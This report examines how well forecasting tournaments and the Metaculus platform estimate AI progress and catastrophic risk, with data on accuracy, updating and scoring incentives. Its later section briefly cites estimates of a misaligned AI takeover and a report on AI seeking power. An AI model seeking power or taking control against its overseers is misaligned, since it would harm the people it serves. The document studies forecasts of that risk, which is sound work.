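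The forecasters did badly on the AI questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks (maths problems, exam questions across many subjects, and reading comprehension) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
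| MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of these outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, so the evidence they provide is probably closer to that of a single question. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes the outcomes were independent.

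On climate technology, the experts' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI result gives officials a modest reason to lean towards the AI experts when estimating how soon AI will reach some capability, and the institute's newer standing panel on AI progress should give a better test.

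### No link between accuracy and worry

The institute then compared each person's short-run accuracy with their estimates of catastrophe and extinction by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not lean towards high or low estimates of risk.

If skill carried over from 2024 to 2100, the accurate forecasters should be closer to the truth about 2100 than everyone else. They would then differ from the rest in a consistent direction, unless the rest were scattered evenly on both sides of the truth. They showed no such consistent difference. But there were only 38 questions, and most people answered only some of them, so luck must account for a good deal of anyone's score. If only a tenth of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.13, which is too small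 to distinguish reliably from zero with 169 participants.

More questions of the same kind may not fix this. Karger found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made nearly the same short-run forecasts. If two people make the same forecasts for 2024, the results from that year can't show which of them is right about 2100. Participants in the adversarial collaboration also looked for a question that would separate them by 2030 and found only weak ones. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

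Accurate forecasters in the tournament held much the same range of views on extinction as inaccurate ones, so the extinction estimates would probably have hardly changed if the institute had weighted participants by their scores on the 38 questions. This weakens the case for trusting extinction estimates from any format, including Cooke's classical model. The same problem applies to a forecasting website with an excellent record on elections and benchmark scores. Its record is a good reason to believe its next benchmark forecast, but nobody has yet shown that a good record makes extinction forecasts more reliable, whether they come from a panel, a website or a single forecaster.

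### One in 20, or one in 15 million

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose estimates changed greatly when the question was presented differently. Asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction through AI, which fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. The organisers then asked the same people for the chance as "1 in X" and showed them eight to ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities, such as being killed by lightning. The median fell to one in 15 million for extinction from any cause and one in 30 million for extinction through AI.

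The change in wording lowered the estimate from 5% to one in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss falls from 400 million lives to about 530. A cost-benefit analysis of AI safety based on these estimates would therefore depend heavily on which wording was used.

The second version changed both the scale and the list of examples, so the drop can't be attributed to the "1 in X" scale alone. In a follow-up, the organisers removed the least likely examples, and several people picked the lowest number left. They may have meant only that extinction is very unlikely, and taken the specific number from the list. The percentage scale may well have raised estimates in a similar way, since people mostly use percentages for things like elections and rain and may treat 1% as the smallest answer available.

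Examples can also make people more accurate. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she raised her estimate to one in 70,000. The actual figure is around one in 50,000. Extinction estimates have no known answer to check against, so nobody can say whether the examples made the median estimates more or less accurate.

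By the time of the interview, the institute had not run the experiment on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A critic replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still matter. That is right, because cutting the experts' 3% by a factor of 750 gives one in 25,000. The institute put better ways of eliciting low probabilities on its research agenda in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. Until someone runs the test, the same doubt applies to other surveys that ask for percentages, including the MIT study, whose 100-point format probably nudged experts towards whole numbers.

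### Working with both numbers

Economists have used the forecasts anyway. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines whether faster science is worth the added risk of engineered pandemics, and treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for that risk without assuming it is correct. The results depended heavily on whether Clancy used the superforecasters' numbers or the experts'. Karger considers this the right way to use the forecasts. The disagreement doesn't matter for a decision that comes out the same at 0.3% and at 3%, but if the decision changes, an official has learned that the case for it rests on a number nobody can defend.

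Some decisions don't require a probability estimate. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks to humanity, and both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception was a question about dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. In the closing survey, the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second.

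## The Good Judgment Project: evidence on updating and dropout

The term "superforecaster" comes from an earlier tournament about world politics. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament from 2011 to 2015 to learn how to get accurate probabilities from a crowd. Five university teams competed on the same questions, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won every year. Its organisers randomly assigned volunteers to different ways of working, which makes their results the main experimental evidence on continuous forecasting.

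### Questions, volunteers and daily scores

Each of the four seasons lasted about nine months. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. They then picked questions from a list, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. The organisers scored each standing forecast daily.

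*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) explains that, to offset the advantage of waiting, the organisers gave each person the average score of others in the same group for the days before their first forecast. The organisers told everyone about this rule in advance.

In the first season, the organisers assigned some people to work alone, some to work alone but see how others had forecast, some to teams and some to a prediction market. They also gave some people 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events happen, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

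### What training, teams and selection added

At the end of the first season, the organisers put the 60 best forecasters, roughly the top 2%, into five teams. These were the first superforecasters. The table gives average Brier scores from the second season for questions that were open for at least a month. The scores are on the doubled scale, where a 50% forecast gets 0.5.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
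|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Everyone's scores improve as the deadline approaches, so comparing groups within a column is fairer. In the first week, untrained people working alone did barely better than a coin flip. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as those people were in the last week, about three months later on a typical question.

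The 60 superforecasters' scores didn't fall back towards the average in the second season, which suggests they hadn't simply been lucky. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that their scores didn't fall back the following year either. Its abstract describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created". The tournament can't show how large each part is, because all 60 moved to elite teams, leaving no comparison group of equally good forecasters who stayed where they were.

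The gains from training and teamwork are smaller, but their cause is clearer because people were randomly assigned to each condition. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that training of under an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four seasons. The advantages of training and teamwork vanished under Schuler and colleagues' timing-adjusted scores, but both had survived when Mellers and colleagues adjusted for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question. Timing is also roughly constant within the first-week column, where untrained teams still beat untrained individuals by 0.08. Teamwork therefore probably helps, but an agency shouldn't expect much from a short course.

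### Combining forecasts when some are out of date

Most volunteers seldom returned to a question. In the second season, people working alone made an average of 1.4 forecasts per question, so on any given day many of the crowd's forecasts could be weeks or months old. People who claimed to be 100% certain were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of a question's life, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to a lack of updating.

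The project tried many ways of combining forecasts. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe the most successful one. The organisers converted each forecast p into log odds, took a weighted average, and multiplied it by a number a, which they estimated from data:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a × [sum of w × ln(p / (1 − p))] / (sum of w)

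P is the combined forecast. The weight w was smaller for older forecasts and larger for people who had been more accurate or put in more effort. Setting a above 1 pushes the result towards 0 or 100%, which forecasters call extremising. They do this because people often hold different pieces of evidence. If five people each have a separate reason to think an event 70% likely, someone who knew all five would be more confident than 70%.

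Suppose the question is whether a prime minister will leave office by the end of the year. In early September, three people forecast 10%, 10% and 15%, and never update their forecasts. Sixty days later the governing coalition collapses, and two other people forecast 80% and 85%. If a forecast's weight halves every 20 days, each of the three old forecasts now counts an eighth as much as a new one.

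| Method | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 40% |
| Average of log odds, equal weights | 35% |
| The same, with old forecasts discounted | 73% |
| The same, with a = 1.5 | 82% |

The plain average of 40% is misleading because nobody who has heard the news believes it. Discounting removes most of the distortion, and extremising then brings the forecast close to what the two informed people think. If the prime minister leaves, the ordinary Brier score improves from 0.36 with the plain average to 0.03 with discounting and extremising. If the prime minister stays in office, it worsens from 0.16 to 0.67.

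Discounting old forecasts also has a drawback when there is no news. A two-month-old forecast may still be good, and discarding it leaves a smaller crowd whose errors cancel out less well. The right discount rate depends on how fast the subject changes, and organisers can estimate it only from resolved questions.

The full method beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%. Some of that gap may have come from starting with better forecasters.

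### Polls against markets

A prediction market weights forecasts without anyone having to design the weights, because traders who have been right before have more money to bet with, and someone who has seen the latest news can profit by moving an outdated price. In theory, markets should "always win", as Tetlock put it in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

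*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compares prediction markets with forecasting polls, using more than 2,400 participants and 261 events over two seasons. The organisers randomly assigned people to trade in a market, forecast alone or forecast in teams. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But the team polls were more accurate than the market once the researchers discounted old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and recalibrated the result. According to Penn Today, the researchers excluded superforecasters from the comparison, so a few exceptional forecasters don't explain the polls' advantage.

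The polls' lead was largest at the start of long-running questions, which is encouraging for anyone who wants early warnings, although those questions stayed open for only months. A market would have particular trouble forecasting human extinction, because nobody could collect on a winning bet.

Markets and polls can also complement each other. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019), market traders stated their own probabilities as well as trading. Combining these probabilities with the market prices gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone, so the prices did not fully reflect what the traders knew.

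*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) cites later research suggesting that the skill of a crowd's members may affect its accuracy more than how organisers collect forecasts, such as by poll or market, or how they combine them. Other studies, cited there and in an earlier paper by Atanasov and colleagues, found that small crowds picked for past accuracy can beat larger, less selective ones. A government body could run a group of that size itself if it first had a way to identify accurate forecasters.

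### Small, frequent revisions

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that, in the first two seasons, people who updated more often and spent longer on a question before answering were more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues then used data from all four seasons to study the size of updates as well. Their sample was 515 people who worked alone and had revised forecasts on at least ten questions. They measured how people updated on a random half of the questions and how accurate they were on the other half, so that luck on a question couldn't produce a link between the two.

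The table splits the 515 forecasters at the median for each habit. "Frequent" means more than 1.6 forecasts per question, and "small" means an average change of less than 19 percentage points. Scores are again on the doubled scale.

| Updating habit | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 94 | 0.394 |
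| Large and infrequent | 164 | 0.432 |

The size and frequency of updates seem to reflect different abilities. People who made small changes were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct. People who updated often were no more accurate than others at the start but were considerably more accurate by the end. Because the frequent updaters and the others started at the same level, this is the tournament's best evidence that keeping a question open improves forecasts.

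Telling forecasters to make smaller updates would be a mistake. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each update had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller updates made the final forecasts up to 4% worse, while updates 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by only about 0.3%. On the whole, forecasters slightly underreacted to news, and small updates were a sign of a good first forecast.

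Volunteers could confirm an earlier forecast by re-entering the same number, and about a fifth of all forecasts were confirmations. Volunteers who did this more often were slightly less accurate.

Frequent updaters may have been more motivated to begin with. They logged in more often, tried more questions and clicked on more news links. They also knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness. Nobody randomly assigned volunteers to update weekly or monthly, so we can't tell from the tournament how much updating itself improved accuracy. Motivation explains less about the size of updates, because people who made small ones were no more active than others. Among superforecasters, who averaged 5.1 forecasts per question in this data, the link between frequency and accuracy was weaker and no longer statistically significant. Returning to a question for a second or third time may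 therefore help much more than returning for a sixth.

IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, partly supports the keenness explanation. In its 2018 season, unpaid volunteers chose how many forecasts to make, and early on, the number they had made predicted their later accuracy better than their scores did. In 2019, one research group paid workers who all had to make a minimum number of forecasts every week. Activity then predicted accuracy less well than past scores did, probably because everyone was about equally active. The paid workers also had much less education than the volunteers, so payment wasn't the only difference.

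The Good Judgment Project also had no group that had to answer once and leave, so the organisers never compared continuous forecasting with a one-off panel of similar people. Researchers have to infer the benefit of revising from the habits of those who chose to revise.

### Who stayed, and who did the work

Mellers and colleagues report that 7% of participants dropped out during the first season and 3% during the second. Both rates are low compared with the 21% who left the three-round MIT panel. But the organisers counted only people who had already completed two hours of tests, and those tests probably deterred many less committed people.

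More people dropped out between the seasons. The first season began with 2,246 participants and the second with 1,648, of whom 86%, or about 1,420, were returning. Roughly 830 of the original group, or 37%, therefore did not take part in the second season, although the organisers had invited them back.

Those who stayed didn't contribute equally. In the second season, superforecasters on average answered 95 questions each and made 7.8 forecasts per question, while the other people in the polls answered about 63 questions and made about 1.5 forecasts per question. Multiplying these averages suggests that the 60 superforecasters, 6% of the people in the polls, made about a third of the forecasts. The number of users a forecasting website reports can therefore be much larger than the group that keeps its forecasts up to date.

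The published accuracy results also describe forecasters who stayed active. Chang and colleagues analysed only those who had tried more than 30 questions in a season, and Atanasov and colleagues required updates on at least ten questions. An agency that opened a forecasting site to its staff would have many users who were less active, and should expect worse individual scores.

Payment, recognition and teamwork may have kept volunteers involved. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions received $150 in the first season and $250 in the second, whatever their accuracy, and returning participants got another $100. Leaderboards displayed the best scores, and the top performers became superforecasters. Teammates shared articles and argued about the evidence. Because everyone who met the minimum received the same payment, the results don't show how much the money mattered.

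The Hybrid Forecasting Competition shows how many people can drop out when they have less reason to stay. In the 2018 season, 1,939 volunteers assigned to one research group completed its entry tests, which took about 51 minutes. Only 559 of them (29%) made a forecast, and 326 (17%) made at least five. Those 326 tried an average of 14 of the 188 questions. The following year's paid workers had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session, and tried an average of 55 of 398 questions.

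The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* describes a stricter arrangement for researchers who predict the results of social science studies. Panellists receive $200 every six months if they complete 80% of the projects, which usually means 12 to 20 surveys. After a year, the more accurate half get another $300. Staff email people who are about to miss the target.

This payment rule should produce a fairly complete set of answers, which makes forecasters easier to compare. The Good Judgment Project required volunteers to answer only 25 questions, less than a third of the 85 that counted towards first-season scores, so they could skip questions they found difficult. Neither rule pays people to revisit old questions, so an organiser who wants up-to-date forecasts has to pay for revisions, as the weekly sessions in effect did, or rely on the few people who enjoy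 making them.

### How much carries over to AI catastrophe

Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project could usually draw on records of similar past events. In September 2011, the organisers asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the rate at which such events had happened in earlier four-month periods, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, where 2 is the worst possible score, and untrained individuals did slightly better with 1.31.

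The trained teams' scores on the other questions showed that their method usually worked, so one surprise doesn't mean they forecast badly. People forecasting an AI catastrophe have no comparable past rate to start from, and they won't have a hundred similar questions on which to recover from a surprise.

Atanasov and colleagues caution that their results may not hold where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, where a few announcements contain most of the information. AI news can also arrive in large jumps, for example when a model passes a virology test years before experts expected it to. A forecaster who always moved by a point or two would then react too slowly. But the tournament did include upheavals such as the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis, and small updates were still associated with greater accuracy in a separate analysis of questions where the status quo had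 changed.

Extremising would be a more serious problem. With a at 1.5, as in the earlier example, it would lower the 3% chance of AI extinction by 2100 that AI experts gave in the persuasion tournament to about 0.5%. It would lower a 1% forecast to 0.1%. These reductions would be reasonable if each expert had independent evidence that the risk was low, but many of them have read the same arguments. Organisers can't estimate the right value of a from past extinctions, so they should report the unadjusted median for this kind of question.

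Finding skilled people is difficult for the same reason. Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend starting with thousands of forecasters, asking them at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. They note that this doesn't work for questions that take many years to resolve, and suggest using other signs of skill, including how people update. On catastrophe questions, though, organisers would have to measure updates in log odds. A move from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point and would count as a tiny update in the tournament, but it multiplies the odds by about ten, as does a move from 50% to 91%.

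A crowd like this is much better suited to questions about AI that resolve within a year, such as whether a laboratory will report that its model has crossed a stated danger threshold. Officials would need the answers as numbers. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues describe how, in 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion had about a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean better odds. Rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest ten points made them significantly less accurate, so a scale with a few broad categories would lose some of the information in their forecasts.

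An agency should choose members for their accuracy on AI questions. Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament had strong records on world politics, but they gave the actual results on AI benchmarks less than half the probability that experts did. If sign-ups became active forecasters at the same rate as in the 2018 hybrid season, the agency would need to recruit about 7,000 people to have 2,000 to choose from.

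## Metaculus and its standing questions on AI catastrophe

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, already has the large volunteer crowd that a government agency would struggle to recruit. Two of its questions about AI catastrophe opened in 2018 and 2019 and will close around 2100. In mid-2026 the crowd gave a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one happened, would be caused by AI, and a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would kill at least 95% of humanity. Hundreds of people had answered each question, but a few dozen of them largely determined the published figures.

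### How the community prediction works

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus, enter a probability, and change it at any time until the question closes. The headline figure, called the community prediction, is a median weighted towards recent forecasts. Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast, ranks these forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the nth one a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with 468 forecasters, the newest 28 forecasts hold half the weight and the oldest 234 hold about 0.1%.

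The formula solves the Good Judgment Project's problem of volunteers who never came back, but it leaves a much smaller crowd than the forecaster count suggests. Metaculus also withdraws forecasts that their owners don't confirm, but this hardly matters here because those forecasts have almost no weight by then. The default limit is 10% of the question's lifetime. On a question open for 81 years that is about eight years, so a forecast from 2019 can stand until 2027.

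In late 2023, Metaculus replaced its points with scores that, according to its *Scores FAQ*, count toward annual medals and, in some tournaments, cash prizes. The main score for a yes-or-no question, the Baseline score, is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 50% forecast scores 0, and near-certainty in the right answer scores almost 100. The score is averaged over the question's whole lifetime, with days without a forecast counted as zero, so people who expect to do better than a 50% forecast have a reason to start early.

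Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on these questions. The superforecasters in the persuasion tournament put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2050 at 0.03%, which is too low to enter on the site.

### The Ragnarök questions

Tamay began asking in October 2018, in *Ragnarök Question Series*, about catastrophes from AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and other causes. A catastrophe here means that at least 10% of humanity dies within five years, and near extinction means that at least 95% dies within 25 years. In sequence, Tamay asks whether there will be a catastrophe by 2100, whether AI will be the cause if there is one, and whether an AI catastrophe will bring near extinction.

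Tamay later multiplied the answers together in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, using a version of the crowd forecast that gave more weight to people with good records. The estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 3.06% in June 2022 to 6.16% in September 2023, and the chance of near extinction through AI rose from 1.56% to 3.39%. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those dates, and forecasters may well have been responding to them.

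The later changes are harder to explain that way. In September 2024, the community prediction on the question about AI as the cause was 35%, with 368 forecasters. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), it was 36.9% with 380 forecasters and 30% with 384. By mid-2026, the median was 25%, with 468 forecasters.

The median fell from 36.9% to 30% while only four people joined, and this could have happened without any outside event. Four new forecasts out of 384 hold about a tenth of the weight. The middle half of the weighted forecasts had run from 15% to 75%, a range so wide that four low forecasts alone could have pulled the median down to about 32%. One or two revisions by earlier forecasters would account for the rest.

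Turnover could also explain most of the fall from 30% to 25%. The question gained 84 forecasters over that period, so forecasts made since the count stood at 384 carry nearly 90% of the weight. Some of these may be revisions by earlier forecasters, but the 25% could still come from an almost entirely different group than the 30%, and the newer group may have joined for different reasons. In early 2025 Metaculus reported that more than 17,000 people had registered for a contest it ran with Bridgewater, an investment firm. People who join through such a contest may worry less about AI than the site's early users did.

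The forecast on the second question moved further. In September 2024, the community put the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of people at 65%. Metaculus has also shown 45%, from 241 forecasters, and in mid-2026 it showed 30%, from 329. If AI causes 35% of catastrophes and 65% of those bring near extinction, then 23% of all catastrophes are near extinctions caused by AI. With 25% and 30%, the share is 7.5%. An official who follows the two questions would conclude that this share fell by two thirds in under two years. In that time, AI passed the virology test years ahead of the experts' forecast.

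That conclusion could still be right. Forecasters may have found it reassuring that much more capable models had caused no catastrophe. The first question is also about AI's share of the risk, so a rise in the danger of nuclear war would lower the answer even if AI were just as dangerous as before. But changes in who answers could produce the same numbers. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* found that on questions with few predictions, changes in the forecast tend to reverse, as random noise would. On questions with the most predictions, changes have a slight tendency to continue, which suggests that the crowd is a little slow to react to news.

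Metaculus records who made each forecast and when, so it could show how much of each change came from existing forecasters revising their forecasts and how much came from new forecasters joining. A curve based only on people who had forecast both before and after a given date would be much more informative than the one on the question page.

### Scores that nobody will collect

A commenter on Metaculus joked that the best strategy on human extinction is to enter the lowest possible probability, because it earns the most points if humanity survives and nobody will care about the score otherwise.

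The joke's arithmetic is correct. Suppose Grace thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction by some date. The table compares the Baseline scores of her honest forecast and the lowest forecast the site accepts.

| Forecast | Score if humanity survives | Score if it doesn't | Expected score if both count | Expected score if nobody collects after extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85 | −232 | 53 | 76 |
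| 0.1% | 99.9 | −897 | 0.2 | 90 |

When both outcomes count, the score punishes Grace severely for understating the risk. Without the penalty for extinction, she does better by entering 0.1%.

For a question about 2100, though, cheating earns almost nothing. One reader of Tamay's post guessed a 6% chance that Metaculus will exist in 2100, a 1% chance that a given user will be alive, and a 15% chance that the user will still care. The chance of all three is about one in 10,000. Another reader rightly concluded that even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the temptation to cheat. But honest effort also earns almost nothing, which is why the persuasion tournament's organisers turned to reciprocal scoring. The temptation is more serious on questions about 2030, when most users will still be around.

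The Ragnarök questions add a complication because they depend on a catastrophe happening first. If none happens by 2100, Metaculus would annul the questions under its usual rules and score nobody. Forecasters would be scored only if a catastrophe killed at least a tenth of the world's population and Metaculus was still running afterwards. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI would cause 25% of catastrophes, that half of those AI catastrophes would leave nobody to run the site, and that the site would survive all the others. AI would then cause 12.5 out of every 87.5 scored catastrophes, or 14%, so if she cared only about her score, she would enter 14% instead of 25%.

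The more ordinary problem is shallow forecasting. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) reports the opinion of one of its authors, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community median. Copied forecasts add no information, and people who make them seldom update. Metaculus has since changed its scoring and now hides the community prediction when a question opens. But one of its leaderboards still adds up scores across questions, so a user with an hour to spare will score more points by forecasting ten questions about next month than one about 2100.

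Prediction markets pay money, but traders would have the same difficulty collecting after an extinction, which pushes prices down. The long wait for a payout can push prices up. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an AI catastrophe happens by 2100 trades at 20 cents, and a trader is sure the true probability is 3%. She can bet against it by paying 80 cents for a contract that pays $1 if there is no catastrophe. She expects 97 cents back in 74 years, a return of about 0.26% a year. At 4% interest, the same 80 cents would grow to about $14.60. No sensible trader would make the bet, so the price can stay at 20 cents even if everyone thinks it is much too high. An exchange could fix this by paying interest on the money it holds.

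### Paying people before 2100

One remedy is to settle the question early by asking a later panel. People forecast what probability a named group of experts will assign in 2030 to extinction by 2100, and the organisers pay the forecasters that year. Reciprocal scoring works on a similar principle, but the experiment that supports it used only short-run questions.

Traders on a play-money market have already bet on the probability of an extremely bad outcome for humanity that AI researchers will give in a later survey. In March 2026 the market's creator extended the deadline because the 2024 survey results were still not out. The result also depends on the survey's wording. In 2022 the researchers' median was 5% on a general question about AI's long-run effects and 10% on a question about losing control of it. A trader could be right about how worried researchers are and still lose the bet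 because the market used the other question.

If the panel's members already use the available evidence well, the best forecast of their 2030 median is close to their median today. Such a market would then add information only when traders know something the panel doesn't, or expect its membership to change.

For important questions, Metaculus has the Resolution Council, a named person or group with authority to decide how a question resolves. This helps when people may disagree about what happened, such as whether an AI system meets a definition of general intelligence, but it does not solve the problem of rewards that arrive decades late.

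### The record on AI questions that resolved

The Metaculus community's forecasts on AI are better than guessing, though not by much on yes-or-no questions. Three Metaculus staff members scored the community's forecasts on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. The average Brier score was 0.207, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. A version that gave more weight to forecasters with good records scored 0.182. On 88 questions that asked for a number or a date, the community's average error score was 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that treated every value in the range as equally likely.

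The staff were answering a claim that the platform's AI forecasts were close to chance. They point out that some questions are hard to predict, and that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time on this set. This is a fair defence of the crowd's calibration, but it doesn't make the forecasts more informative for someone who has to act on them. For comparison, the community prediction scored 0.108 on all questions that resolved in 2021, although those may have been easier.

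Early forecasts matter most to an official, but there is little evidence of how accurate they are. On the 13 AI questions with a Metaculus record going back a full year before resolution, the community prediction at that point scored 0.254, no better than a coin flip. The version weighted by forecasters' track records did much better, scoring 0.107, though 13 questions are too few to establish much. Metaculus stopped supporting the weighted version in November 2024.

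Cash prizes didn't obviously make forecasts more accurate. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from a tournament that offered them. The forecasts narrowly beat chance and did worse than the site's average on questions of the same type. Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Having more forecasters on a question didn't improve accuracy, at least within the 25 to 100 that these questions attracted.

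A Metaculus researcher objected that Prieto had scored the forecasts as they stood when each question closed, often more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual for the site. But anyone who uses a forecast about AI to plan ahead also has to rely on it long before the answer is known.

*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that forecasts were less accurate on questions where the crowd changed its mind more. This is compatible with the Good Judgment Project's finding that people who updated often were more accurate, because the Metaculus result compares questions rather than people. A question that keeps surprising forecasters will have both more changes in the crowd forecast and worse scores.

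Metaculus's best-known AI forecast is for when the first general AI system will arrive. In mid-2026, the median forecast was February 2033, from about 1,900 forecasters, with the middle half of the distribution running from March 2029 to June 2041. The median for a "weakly general" system, which has to pass an easier set of tests, was June 2028. The forecast for general AI was about fifty years away in 2020 and had moved up to around 2031 by the end of 2024, but it has since moved about two years later.

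The long shift to earlier dates shows that an open question can record a large change of opinion that a survey from 2020 would have missed, and that the early forecasts were probably very wrong. The recent slip to later dates is puzzling, because forecasters generally underestimated AI progress over this period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. The question's definition may partly explain the slip, since a system can do remarkable mathematics and still fail one of the required tests.

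### Eleven people at 25%, and a crowd at 2%

In September 2022 Samotsvety, a small forecasting group, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25% (Samotsvety 2022). Metaculus forecasts at the time implied about a 2% to 2.5% chance of an AI catastrophe, roughly a tenth as high. A reader asked whether one group was known to be better, or whether forecasts of such risks were just unreliable.

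Much of the gap may come from differences between the questions. Samotsvety asked about AI taking control, which could happen without mass deaths, while the Ragnarök questions cover only events that kill at least 10% of humanity. Samotsvety also assumed that no other catastrophe would happen before sufficiently advanced AI arrived, which raises its estimate a little.

The groups were also very different. Samotsvety had eleven forecasters, most of whom had joined because of strong records on other platforms. They had spent several weekly meetings discussing a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI might seek power. The person who wrote up Samotsvety's estimates guessed that fewer than 20% of Metaculus's AI forecasters had done comparable work, and so gave the platform's AI estimates little weight. But some Samotsvety members had joined through social connections, and the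 group leaned towards effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. The five members not heavily involved in the movement gave 14%, still about six times Metaculus's figure.

The eleven forecasters' individual estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group dropped the highest and lowest and averaged the rest on the odds scale, which gives 25% but doesn't show how much they disagreed. Their strong forecasting records evidently didn't lead them to agree, just as accuracy in the persuasion tournament didn't predict participants' views on extinction.

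Samotsvety's members may also give higher estimates of catastrophe in general. In Samotsvety (2024), three of them put the risk from biological weapons at 2.2%, and one noted that Metaculus's estimate was about 0.5% for a biological catastrophe killing hundreds of millions of people a year. The definitions differ here as well. Before comparing a panel's number with a website's, an official should check that both describe the same event and find out how each group's forecasters came to take part.

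### Why use an open platform at all

The best argument for Metaculus is that its faults are visible. Anyone can look up the number of forecasters, the history of the median and the scores on resolved questions. One reader of Tamay's post suggested that other sources may have larger errors that nobody can see. The MIT Delphi study supports this, because its paper doesn't report how far the experts' estimates moved between rounds. On Metaculus, a reader can find in a few minutes a seven-point drop that coincided with the arrival of four new forecasters.

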